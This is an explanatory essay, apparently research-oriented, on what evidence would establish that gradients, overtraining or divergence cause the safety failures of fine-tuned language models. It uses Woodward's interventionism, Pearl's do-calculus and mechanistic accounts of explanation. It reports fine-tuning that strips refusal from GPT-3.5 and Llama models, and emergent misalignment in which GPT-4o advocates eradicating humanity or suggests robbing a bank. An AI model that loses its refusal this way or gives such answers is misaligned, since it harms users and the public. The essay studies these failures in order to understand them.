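# What evidence would confirm a training-dynamics explanation of an alignment failure

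## What is a training-dynamics explanation of an alignment failure?

A training-dynamics explanation accounts for a model's behaviour by what happened to its parameters, gradients or outputs during training. Researchers mostly offer such explanations for language models that have lost their safety behaviour. For example, a model that used to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions starts to comply after further training, often on data that has nothing to do with bombs. Some researchers attribute this to unusually large gradients at certain points in the answer, others to training that went on too long. Developers who accept the first explanation will try to shrink the gradients, while those who accept the second will stop training sooner.

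### How a model gains and loses its safety behaviour

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers set the parameters in stages. During pretraining, they adjust the parameters on a very large body of text until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text.

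Alignment training comes after that. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) points out that predicting tokens is a different aim from being helpful, truthful and harmless, and that alignment is supposed to close the gap. The usual methods are instruction tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes answers that people rate highly more probable. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller dataset, but in this literature the word usually means the stage after alignment, when a customer or researcher adapts the finished model to their own task.

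The most visible result of alignment is that models refuse harmful requests. Their refusals usually open with stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". This uniformity is one reason researchers look for the cause of a failure in the first few tokens of the answer.

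The standard score for loss of refusal is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal H}\mathbf 1\big[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))=\text{unsafe}\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the model with those parameters, and $\mathcal H$ for the set of test requests. The bracket equals 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The judge is normally another language model with written grading instructions. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, GPT-4 graded answers to 330 requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted towards their harmfulness rate.

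The attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of requests as well as on the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. It argues that two ASRs can be compared if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each ASR validly measures its own. The paper covers attacks through prompts, but the same caution applies to fine-tuning. If a new judge caused half of a rise in ASR, the training gradients can explain at most the other half.

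### Two failures

The older finding is that fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than 20 US cents, and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Harmless data had a smaller effect. One pass over Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in the same model and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

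Harmless data looks much more damaging when the fine-tuning is more aggressive. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, with five passes over the data and a higher learning rate, and its ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In the same run, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Refusal declined most, but any explanation of that loss has to allow for the general damage to the model.

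Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some advocated eradicating humanity. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the same was true of models trained on insecure code when the prompts presented it as teaching material.

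Emergent misalignment does not require training on code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found it in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not in models trained on correct advice about the same subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

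Loss of refusal and emergent misalignment are easy to confuse because both produce harmful text. A model that has lost refusal complies with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to people who didn't ask for them. Emergent misalignment is also usually scored differently. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. Domingues and colleagues further require that the bad behaviour lie outside the subject of the training data and not be a mere loss of ability.

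Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) give an unusually plain training-dynamics explanation of emergent misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. When they tested checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the effect appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the coding task. They conclude that training past that point causes it. Others attribute the same failure to a "persona" already latent in the model, or to the intention implied by the data, and Domingues and colleagues consider the question unsettled.

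### The quantities these explanations cite

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the answers in the training data. For each token of an answer one takes the probability that the model gave it, takes the negative logarithm, and adds up:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $x$ is a request from the dataset $D$, $y$ its answer, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ everything in the answer before it. A token to which the model gave a probability near 1 adds almost nothing, while an unexpected token adds a lot.

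The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, which says how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The gradient norm is the length of this list, read as a vector. For a single token position it is

$$\|g_t\|_2=\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big\|_2$$

The gradient tends to be large where the model gave the training token a low probability. An aligned model gives a low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, so we should expect some concentration of gradient there whether or not it causes the alignment failure.

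One gradient step moves all the parameters a little way against the gradient, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_k)$$

In this plain version, the distance moved is the learning rate times the gradient norm. Many fine-tuning runs, including those of Qi and colleagues on Llama-2, instead use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each parameter. With AdamW, a large gradient norm doesn't guarantee a large movement, so measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other.

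KL divergence measures how far one model's next-token probabilities lie from another's. At position $t$, with $v$ running over all possible tokens, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{(t)}=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the aligned model starts an answer with "I" 90% of the time and with "Sure" the other 10%, and fine-tuning swaps these probabilities. The divergence at the first position is then about 1.76, compared with zero if the two models gave the same probabilities. The gradient norm is measured at one point in training, whereas the divergence compares the outputs of two trained models.

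Fisher information connects movement in the parameters to change in the outputs. It is a matrix $F$ that says, for every direction in which the parameters could move, how strongly a small move $\delta$ would alter the model's probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\delta}\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F(\theta)\,\delta$$

Local curvature is like the steepness of a bowl with the current model at the bottom. The parameters can move far with little effect in directions where the sides rise gently, but not where they are steep. Guo and colleagues estimate $F$ for one block of the network at a time, using the gradients on a fixed set of refusals, and report its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. Their estimate is a proxy for $F$, because the formula requires answers sampled from the model itself.

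### From the data to the behaviour

Every training-dynamics explanation has three causal steps. First, the data and the optimiser settings (learning rate, batch size, number of passes, random seed) produce a path through parameter space, $\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$. Second, the path ends in an internal state, meaning the final parameters and the activations they produce when the model reads a prompt. Third, that state produces the behaviour being explained.

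It is easy to skip the middle of the causal chain, which is how the training settings changed the model in ways that led to the behaviour. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca with larger learning rates and smaller batches, harmfulness generally increased. This links the settings to the behaviour but doesn't show what happened in between. They suggest that large, unstable updates were responsible, but this is a conjecture. Wang and colleagues studied the last step, from the model's internal state to its behaviour. They found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they label a "toxic persona". Pushing the original model along this direction produced misaligned answers, and pushing misaligned models the opposite way suppressed them. This result would hold however training had produced the misalignment.

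The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) credits Wesley Salmon with distinguishing the etiological side of an explanation, which traces how something came about, from the constitutive side, which describes its inner workings. A training-dynamics explanation is primarily etiological, but it must also address the model's inner workings because gradients are gone once training ends. A large gradient at the third step can affect what a deployed model does only through changes that remain in the final parameters.

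### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "safety broke because gradients were largest on the first tokens" summarizes an argument by Qi, Panda and colleagues, who measured these gradients while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples. Readers can interpret the sentence in four ways, and papers often switch between these meanings without marking the change.

A training-dynamics explanation may be a claim about prediction, such as that fine-tuning runs with larger gradients on the first tokens end with a higher attack success rate (ASR). A table of runs is enough to check this. The claim could be true even if those gradients didn't cause the higher ASR. Datasets with harmful answers might produce large gradients on the first tokens because the model gives their openings low probability, but destroy refusal through training on the later tokens. The first-token gradients would still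 warn of a high ASR, which is enough for some purposes.

A training-dynamics explanation may be a claim about what would happen under a change, for example that the model would have gone on refusing if someone had made the first-token gradients smaller and altered nothing else that matters. A developer needs to know this before building a defence, and the evidence has to come from an intervention, which is roughly a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable.

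The sentence could also mean that the gradients mediate the effect of the data, in the causal-inference sense that the harmful examples raised the ASR by producing large first-token gradients. If so, holding those gradients at the level a harmless dataset would produce should remove most of the difference in ASR between the two datasets. This claim can be false even if shrinking the gradients protects the model. Suppose harmful and harmless data produce equally large first-token gradients, but only the harmful data break refusal. Shrinking the gradients might still protect the model by slowing all learning at those positions, but gradient size could not explain why the harmful data are worse.

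On the most demanding reading, large first-token gradients are part of the mechanism that produces the failure. Supporting this claim requires showing which parameters the gradients changed, how those changes lowered the probability of "I cannot", and how an answer that opens some other way leads to harmful content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between cause and mechanism with medicine. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery while its mechanism of action remains entirely unknown.

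### Why this run and not that one

None of these readings settles exactly what needs explaining. Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* argues that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that the answer depends on the "that", which he calls the foil. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years. But if a neighbouring country had the same drought and no famine, the drought does not explain why India has a famine and its neighbour does not. India's lack of stored food may explain that. On Lipton's account, an explanatory cause is one that made the difference between the effect and the foil.

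The insecure-code experiments are an example. The vulnerabilities in the code are a good explanation of why GPT-4o became misaligned when the model trained on secure code did not. But the model trained with teaching-material prompts also saw vulnerable code and did not become misaligned. The vulnerabilities cannot explain that difference, but the framing of the requests can.

The claim that gradients are larger on the first tokens than on later ones doesn't specify which contrast it is meant to explain. It compares positions within one run, so it may help explain why the model's openings changed more than its later text. To explain why this run lost refusal and another kept it, the gradients would have to differ between the runs. A peak on the first tokens that appears in both runs can't explain that difference.

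Lipton adds that two real cases seldom differ in only one cause, and that ideally we would compare a case with itself. Training comes closer to this than history does, since a researcher can start again from the same parameters with the same data, but the results still differ. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated runs, changing only the random seed. In their most extreme case, a small Llama model after four passes over a harmless dataset, the fraction of unsafe requests the model fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Random sampling of the answers caused some of this spread. A gap of that size between two single runs could therefore be due to the seed and the sampling alone, regardless of what their gradients looked like.

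## When does a training variable count as a cause?

Repeating each run with many seeds would average out this noise, but it wouldn't show that large gradients cause failures. Runs with large gradients may also differ from the others in some way that causes the failures. The philosopher James Woodward addresses this problem in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He argues that one variable causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second, a view called interventionism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies this view to the inner workings of language models. The difficulty is mostly in making the change in the right way, because researchers can rarely change a gradient or a divergence without changing something else.

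### Woodward's definition

Woodward defines causes relative to a chosen set of variables, such as the learning rate and the attack success rate (ASR). Baumgartner and Drouet quote his definition in *Identifying intervention variables*. $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or the probability distribution of $Y$, while every other variable in the set stays fixed. $X$ is a contributing cause if a chain of direct causes leads from $X$ to $Y$ and some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while the variables off that chain stay fixed.

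This definition is permissive. The learning rate is a cause of lost refusal if a hundredfold increase would produce that loss, even though doubling a tiny learning rate may do nothing. A variable also counts as a cause if it changes the probability of failure without guaranteeing it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward also defines a total cause as a variable that would change the outcome if one intervened on it and let everything else respond. A variable can be a contributing cause without being a total cause if its effects cancel. Suppose a larger batch protects refusal by making updates less noisy, but a team always raises the learning rate along with the batch size, which harms refusal. If the two effects cancelled exactly, batch size would be a contributing cause of failure but not a total cause, and the team would see no change in attack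 success rate however large it made the batch.

An intervention on $X$ works through a further variable $I$, such as a coin toss or a setting in the training code. $I$ has to meet four conditions:

1. $I$ causes $X$.
2. For some values of $I$, $X$ depends on $I$ alone and no longer on its usual causes.
3. Every causal route from $I$ to $Y$ passes through $X$.
4. $I$ is statistically independent of any cause of $Y$ that acts by a route that bypasses $X$.

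A coin toss that decides which patients get a drug meets all four conditions. It determines who takes the drug, does not itself affect recovery, and is unrelated to how ill the patients were.

Baumgartner and Drouet give an example of how the third condition can fail. To test whether depression causes insomnia, researchers might give depressed patients an antidepressant and see whether they sleep better. If the drug is also a sedative, the patients will sleep better even if depression does not cause insomnia. Philosophers call a manipulation like this fat-handed because it changes the target variable and also affects the outcome by another route.

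The encyclopedia entry gives an example that violates the fourth condition. An experimenter sets a barometer's dial by hand, but looks up the air pressure first and sets the dial to match. The dial still predicts storms, although it doesn't cause them. A machine-learning team would make the same mistake if it limited gradients only in the runs it already expected to be safe.

Woodward's conditions for an intervention don't require human action. A natural process counts if it has the right causal features, so a random hardware fault that skipped some updates could qualify.

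### A hundred fine-tuning runs

Suppose a team fine-tunes the same model 100 times, using a high learning rate in 50 runs and a low one in the other 50. For each run, it records whether the gradient norm spiked and whether the model failed, meaning that its attack success rate (ASR) ended above some threshold. Of the high-rate runs, 45 spike and 40 fail. Of the low-rate runs, 5 spike and 5 fail. Within each group, runs are equally likely to fail whether or not they spike.

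| Learning rate | Spike and failure | Spike, no failure | Failure, no spike | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (50 runs) | 36 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Low (50 runs) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| All (100 runs) | 36.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 41.5 |

The counts include half runs because they are averages over many repetitions of the whole experiment. At the high learning rate, 80% of runs fail with or without a spike, and at the low rate 10% do. The bottom row combines the two rates, and there 36.5 of the 50 runs with a spike fail (73%), compared with 8.5 of the 50 without one (17%). Someone who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that spikes cause failures. The learning rate is a confounder because it produces both the spikes and the failures, which makes them correlate although neither causes the other.

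The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this difference. $P(Y\mid X=x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among cases in which one observes that $X$ has the value $x$. $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$ is the probability of $Y$ if someone sets $X$ to $x$. Pearl represents a causal system as a list of equations, one for each variable. To intervene on $X$, he replaces its equation with $X=x$ and leaves the others alone, which cuts $X$ off from its usual causes. In the example, this means that suppressing a spike does not alter the learning rate:

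$$P(\text{fail}\mid do(\text{no spike}))=\sum_{r}P(\text{fail}\mid \text{no spike},r)\,P(r)=0.8\times0.5+0.1\times0.5=0.45$$

where $r$ is the learning rate. Suppressing the spikes in all 100 runs would therefore leave 45 failures, exactly as many as before. Using the low learning rate throughout would leave 10. The team could sensibly use spikes as a warning, but it would gain nothing by removing them.

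This calculation works because the example has only one common cause. Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues argue in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* (2026) that this kind of assumption rarely holds in practice, since most systems of interest are open to influences that nobody has measured. This is less of a problem in fine-tuning than in medicine or economics, because the team chose the batch size, the number of passes and the data, and can look them up. The team may still overlook a common cause, such as a few unusual examples that happened to fall into the same batch, caused a spike and also weakened refusal.

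### Gradients cannot be set alone

It was easy to write $do(\text{no spike})$, but it is hard to carry out. At step $k$ the gradient is

$$g_k=\nabla_\theta L(\theta_k;D_k)$$

where $D_k$ is the current batch of data. The parameters, the batch and the loss function together fix the gradient completely. To get a different gradient, a researcher has to change at least one of them, and each can affect refusal in its own right.

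What researchers can set is the update. After the program has computed the gradient, it moves the parameters by

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,u_k$$

Parameters and gradients form a loop, because the parameters determine the gradient and the gradient changes the parameters. In plain gradient descent, the update $u_k$ equals the gradient $g_k$, but a researcher can break the loop at one step by replacing $u_k$ with any other vector. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* describes a similar loop in nerve cells, where the voltage across the membrane affects the channels that let ions through, and the ions in turn affect the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels did, which let them isolate its effect on the channels.

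The claim that the gradients caused the failure can be trivial. In ordinary fine-tuning, the data affect the parameters only through the gradients. Given the same starting model and optimiser settings, the full sequence of gradients determines the finished model, including everything it does well. An informative claim must identify a feature of the updates that caused the failure, such as their size, their direction or the tokens they come from. Researchers can manipulate each of these features, but all the techniques for doing so have side effects.

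Clipping limits the size of the gradient. If the norm exceeds a threshold $c$, the program shrinks the whole vector until its norm is $c$:

$$u=g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Clipping at a threshold of 1 shrinks a gradient of norm 10 to a tenth of its length. The gradient of a batch combines the contributions of all its tokens, so clipping a spike that came from the first few tokens also shrinks what the model learns from the rest. The clipped run gets less training overall, which might be enough to explain why it keeps refusing. AdamW complicates this because it rescales updates using a running average of the size of past gradients. A spike raises that average and makes the following steps smaller, so clipping the spike can make those steps larger than they would have been.

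Projection changes the direction of the gradient. Let $s$ be the gradient of the loss on a set of refusals. A small step against $g$ changes that loss by about $-\eta\,g\cdot s$, so a negative $g\cdot s$ means that learning the new task makes the refusals less likely. This is gradient conflict. Projection removes the conflicting part:

$$u=g-\frac{g\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

The part of the gradient that projection removes may also have taught the model something the task needs, such as answering directly instead of hedging. Projection also shortens the update, by about 13% if the angle between $g$ and $s$ is 120 degrees. To compute $s$, the researcher has to add refusal examples to a run that otherwise had none. If AdamW rescales the projected gradient afterwards, the final step may again point partly against refusal.

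Token reweighting multiplies each token's term in the loss by a weight $w_t$:

$$L_w(\theta)=-\sum_t w_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Giving the first five tokens a weight of 0.1 cuts their contribution to the current gradient to a tenth and increases the later tokens' share of every update. It also changes what the model learns, because training now puts little pressure on it to begin its answers the way the data does. If refusal survives, the reason may be that the updates were smaller or that the model never learned to begin with "Sure". The same ambiguity applies to the loss that Qi, Panda and colleagues designed to keep the probabilities of the first tokens close to the aligned model's.

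Randomisation does not remove these side effects. If we flip a coin to choose which runs get clipping, clipping will not correlate with the learning rate. This satisfies the fourth condition, but the third can still fail. The encyclopedia entry gives a similar case of an inert drug whose administration produces a placebo effect. Patients who take it recover more often, even in an experiment where the experimenter freely chose who got it.

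Clipping does not satisfy the second condition, because a clipped gradient still depends on the parameters and the data, but this is a smaller problem. The entry describes research by Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines on "soft" interventions, which add a source of variation to a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. For example, an experiment might give people random amounts of money on top of their normal income. Soft interventions can be very informative as long as the added variation affects the outcome only through the target variable.

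Researchers can control for an intervention's side effects by reproducing them without the supposed cause. For clipping, they can shrink updates by the same amount at randomly chosen steps. For projection, they can shorten the gradient equally without changing its direction, and for reweighting, they can reduce the weight of five later tokens. If refusal survives only under the targeted intervention, less training in general is a poor explanation.

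### When a divergence restates the failure

KL divergence raises a different difficulty, because it can describe the same change as the ASR. In the earlier example, fine-tuning cut the chance of opening with "I" from 90% to 10% and raised the chance of opening with "Sure" from 10% to 90%, which gave a divergence of 1.76. Suppose the prompts are harmful requests, and "I" always leads to a refusal and "Sure" to a harmful answer. The ASR has then also risen from 10% to 90%. If it had risen only to 50%, the divergence would have been 0.51. Across many such runs, divergence and ASR would rise together perfectly, because both depend only on how much the first-token probabilities changed.

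A cause has to be distinct from its effect. Woodward quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who points out that speaking does not cause speaking loudly. The two are different, but not separate enough for one to cause the other. Philosophers have often tried to define this separateness by saying that a cause must not logically imply its effect or be part of it. Woodward finds such tests unclear and proposes one he calls independent fixability.

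A set of variables passes Woodward's test, as quoted in Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, if separate interventions could give each variable any of its values in combination with any values of the others. "Could" refers to what logic, mathematics and definitions permit, so a combination that only causal laws prevent still counts as possible. Woodward formulated the test in a debate about causal exclusion, the argument that mental states cannot cause actions because the underlying brain states already fully cause them. His *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) argues that the standard versions of this argument hold the wrong things fixed.

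Saying hello and saying hello loudly fail the test because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello. One impossible combination is enough to fail, even though saying hello quietly is possible. Divergence and ASR fail for the same reason. A model can diverge from the original without losing refusal, for example by refusing in French. But if its divergence is zero at every position of every possible answer to the test requests, it gives the same answers with the same probabilities as the original, so its underlying rate of harmful answers cannot have changed. The divergence between a finished model and its aligned original on the test requests therefore cannot be a cause of that model's ASR on the same requests.

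Some other divergences pass the test. Divergence on harmless questions about cooking could have any value regardless of the ASR on requests for bomb-making instructions. Divergence on the harmful requests at an early checkpoint could also have any value regardless of the ASR at the end of training, because later updates could in principle restore or destroy refusal. Woodward similarly treats a particle's positions at different times as independently fixable. Calling either divergence a cause would still require an experiment that changed it without affecting refusal in some other way.

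Independent fixability also rules out treating the parameters, batch, loss function and gradient of a single step as separate variables in one causal claim, because the first three determine the gradient. Replacing the gradient with the update solves this problem, since a researcher can combine any update with any parameters and data. The learning rate, the number of passes and the choice of dataset also meet the requirement. So do activations such as Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona", because a given activation does not logically determine the model's answer.

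### Invariance, specificity and proportionality

Woodward's definition is permissive, so many variables in a training run will count as causes. In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) argues that true causal claims can differ in how much they explain. He and other interventionists compare such claims by their invariance, specificity and proportionality.

A causal relation is stable to the degree that it would still hold if background conditions changed. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a racist society that denies education to people with dark skin. Changing a girl's genes for skin colour would change whether she learned to read, so the genes count as a cause of her illiteracy. But this relation would disappear without the racism. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment in 2 of 12 models, which suggests that it also depends heavily on background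 conditions. Insecure code can be a cause of misalignment in those two models and still be a poor predictor of misalignment in another model.

A cause can be specific in two senses. The first is that it gives fine control over its effect, as a volume knob does over loudness. The share of harmful examples in the training data may give this kind of control, whereas whether anyone fine-tuned the model at all is like a power switch. The second is that the cause has few other effects. "The training was too aggressive" may correctly explain why Guo and colleagues' Llama model stopped refusing, but it isn't specific in this second sense, because the model also lost general knowledge.

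Proportionality concerns how much detail a description of a cause should include. Baumgartner retells the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks only at red things and is shown a scarlet card, which it pecks. The card's being scarlet did make a difference, but saying only that omits the fact that any other red would have worked too. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* quotes a later definition in which Woodward prefers variables that let us state what depends on what without asserting false dependencies or omitting real ones.

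By this standard the full gradient contains too much detail, since most of its entries could change without affecting refusal. The gradient norm contains too little, because it omits direction. Of two updates with norm 10, one can make "I cannot" more likely and the other less likely.

Total cholesterol presents the same problem. It is the sum of high-density cholesterol, which protects against heart disease, and low-density cholesterol, which promotes it, so the effect of raising a patient's total depends on which kind increased. Woodward calls such manipulations ambiguous and says that a variable counts as a cause only if almost all the ways of producing a given value have the same effect. In *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, Dong likewise links a well-defined intervention to a well-defined effect.

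Nobody can change the gradient norm while holding the whole gradient fixed, but this alone doesn't rule it out as a cause. Baumgartner argued that the same reasoning would make Woodward's 2003 definition rule out mental causes, because nobody can change a person's decision while holding the underlying brain state fixed. Woodward answered that one should not hold fixed whatever the candidate cause consists of. A test of the effects of total cholesterol, for example, should not hold both kinds of cholesterol constant, because together they make up the total. The norm's weakness is that it is ambiguous, since updates with the same norm can affect refusal differently. The component of the update that points against refusal is a better candidate. For a small enough step, all updates with the same component have nearly the same effect on the loss for refusals, whatever else they do. This approximation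 becomes less reliable as the steps get larger and more numerous.

### Objections to interventionism

Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions, which he in turn defines causally, so his account looks circular. He accepts that it cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, but denies that the circularity is vicious. One can check that $I$ is an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ without knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$. The check requires knowing how $I$ affects $X$ and whether $I$ can affect $Y$ other than through $X$. Woodward differs here from Pearl, whose interventions leave every other mechanism intact, apparently including any that connects $X$ to $Y$.

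Baumgartner and Drouet reply that the circularity returns when researchers justify their experiments. To establish that $I$ causes $X$, an interventionist needs an intervention on $I$, then another on whatever produced that intervention, and so on without end. They conclude that experimenters must rely on some other kind of causal knowledge, as everyone who trusts a coin toss does. In fine-tuning, much of this knowledge comes from reading the code, which shows, for example, that a setting changes the learning rate. The code helps much less with the third condition, because it does not show all the ways a smaller update might affect refusal.

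*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that, on one natural reading of what makes an action an intervention, no experiment could refute a causal model that fits the observational data. It also proves that no reading can both avoid this circularity and meet a set of other reasonable requirements. Baumgartner and Drouet recall a historical case in which a similar problem arose in practice, the dispute between Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet over whether life could arise spontaneously. Pasteur's side heated or filtered air to remove any living thing from it, and defenders of spontaneous generation could answer that the treatment had also destroyed something lifeless that was needed to produce life. Similarly, if clipping gradients doesn't prevent an alignment failure, someone who believes gradient spikes cause it can dismiss the experiment as fat-handed, meaning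 that clipping also changed something else that affects the outcome. To keep the hypothesis open to refutation, researchers should say before the experiment what else they expect clipping to change and how they will control for it.

Other critics ask how the account handles causes that nobody can intervene on. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any real process that moved the moon, such as the approach of another massive body, might disturb the tides directly. Woodward replies that the intervention need not be physically possible, as long as a well-supported theory such as Newton's implies what would happen if the moon's pull alone changed. He excludes interventions that are logically or mathematically incoherent, so his reply does not cover a change in the gradient with the parameters, data and loss all held constant. A change in the update is coherent, and researchers can make it.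 They usually have to make it to learn its effect, since no theory comparable to Newton's predicts a model's ASR after a thousand altered steps.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that interventionism treats one way of testing causal claims as the meaning of all of them. Woodward answers that he does not require anyone to perform the intervention and that observational data alone can confirm a causal claim. The data then confirm a claim about what would happen under an intervention. A log of past fine-tuning runs can therefore count as evidence that a high learning rate destroys refusal, if other differences between the runs cannot explain why refusal was lost in those with a high learning rate.

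Critics also object that interventionism doesn't explain what makes its claims about what would have happened true. If smaller updates would have preserved refusal, some underlying law or mechanism must make that so, and the critics would rather define causation by those laws or mechanisms. Woodward agrees that a deeper scientific explanation will normally exist. If patients would recover on a drug, for example, some biochemical process explains why. But he doubts that anyone can describe such processes without again relying on claims about what would happen if things were different. In a language model, the deeper explanation lies in the parameters and activations, and an experiment that only varies the size of the updates and records the ASR will not uncover it.

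## What does a mechanistic explanation add?

Philosophers call an explanation mechanistic when it describes the parts that produce a result and what each part does. An experiment of the kind Woodward describes can establish that changing one variable changes another. A mechanistic explanation adds how the first change produces the second. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition.

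One of their examples is how sodium enters a nerve cell. A channel in the cell's membrane contains a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein. When a nerve signal arrives, the changing voltage repels the charges, which makes the corkscrew turn and open a pore, and sodium ions flow in. The protein and the ions are the entities, and repelling, turning and flowing are the activities. The organisation is the arrangement of the parts and the order and speed of their activities. A channel floating loose inside the cell would have the same parts but would let nothing through the membrane.

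On this view, a complete description of a mechanism leaves no gaps. In a mechanism written as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can say what that activity is, part of the process is unexplained. Machamer and colleagues follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that "cause" means little until a more specific verb, such as "push" or "burn", replaces it. The verb in "Fine-tuning erodes safety" sounds specific, but it doesn't name an activity of any part of the model. A mechanistic version might be that the updates weakened an activation that the model produces when it reads a harmful request, that later layers therefore made "Sure" more probable than "I cannot", and that the model, having begun with "Sure", went on to comply. This explanation may be false, but researchers could check each step.

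A mechanistic explanation can stop before it reaches the smallest parts. Molecular biologists rarely describe chemical bonds in quantum terms, because researchers in each field stop at parts and activities they consider unproblematic. An explanation of why a model refuses a request can likewise stop at a direction in the model's activations without following every multiplication. Millière and Buckner point out that someone could completely describe a language model as one enormous mathematical function and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

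### Possible and actual mechanisms

A description without gaps can still be wrong. Machamer and colleagues distinguish accounts of how something possibly works, how it plausibly works and how it actually works. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that proteins form directly on DNA, with each amino acid fitting into a hole of the right shape. James Watson proposed that the holes were in RNA instead, because the evidence suggested that cells assemble proteins there. His account was easy to follow and fitted what biologists knew. Biologists then found that the RNA in ribosomes, where proteins are assembled, hardly differs between species whose DNA differs a great deal, so it was unlikely to have holes different enough to produce those species' different proteins. The actual mechanism relies on a separate messenger RNA and on hydrogen bonds.

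Craver (2006) adds in *When mechanistic models explain* that some models only summarise data, while others use filler terms that hide missing details. "Persona" could easily become a filler term in explanations of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues gave the term content by finding and manipulating a direction in the model's activations. Without such work, saying that fine-tuning brought out a bad persona would only redescribe the misbehaviour.

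The idea that large gradients on the first tokens overwrote a refusal only a few tokens deep is also easy to follow. That makes it worth testing, but isn't evidence that the failure happened this way. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour of a neural network, and that researchers propose many of them only after seeing the result. Nguyen adds that it is often unclear whether to attribute a behaviour to individual neurons, interactions between layers, the optimisation or the training data. Some of these explanations are compatible, since the data and optimisation can explain how a model came to have a behaviour that its neurons and layers now produce.

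### History and workings

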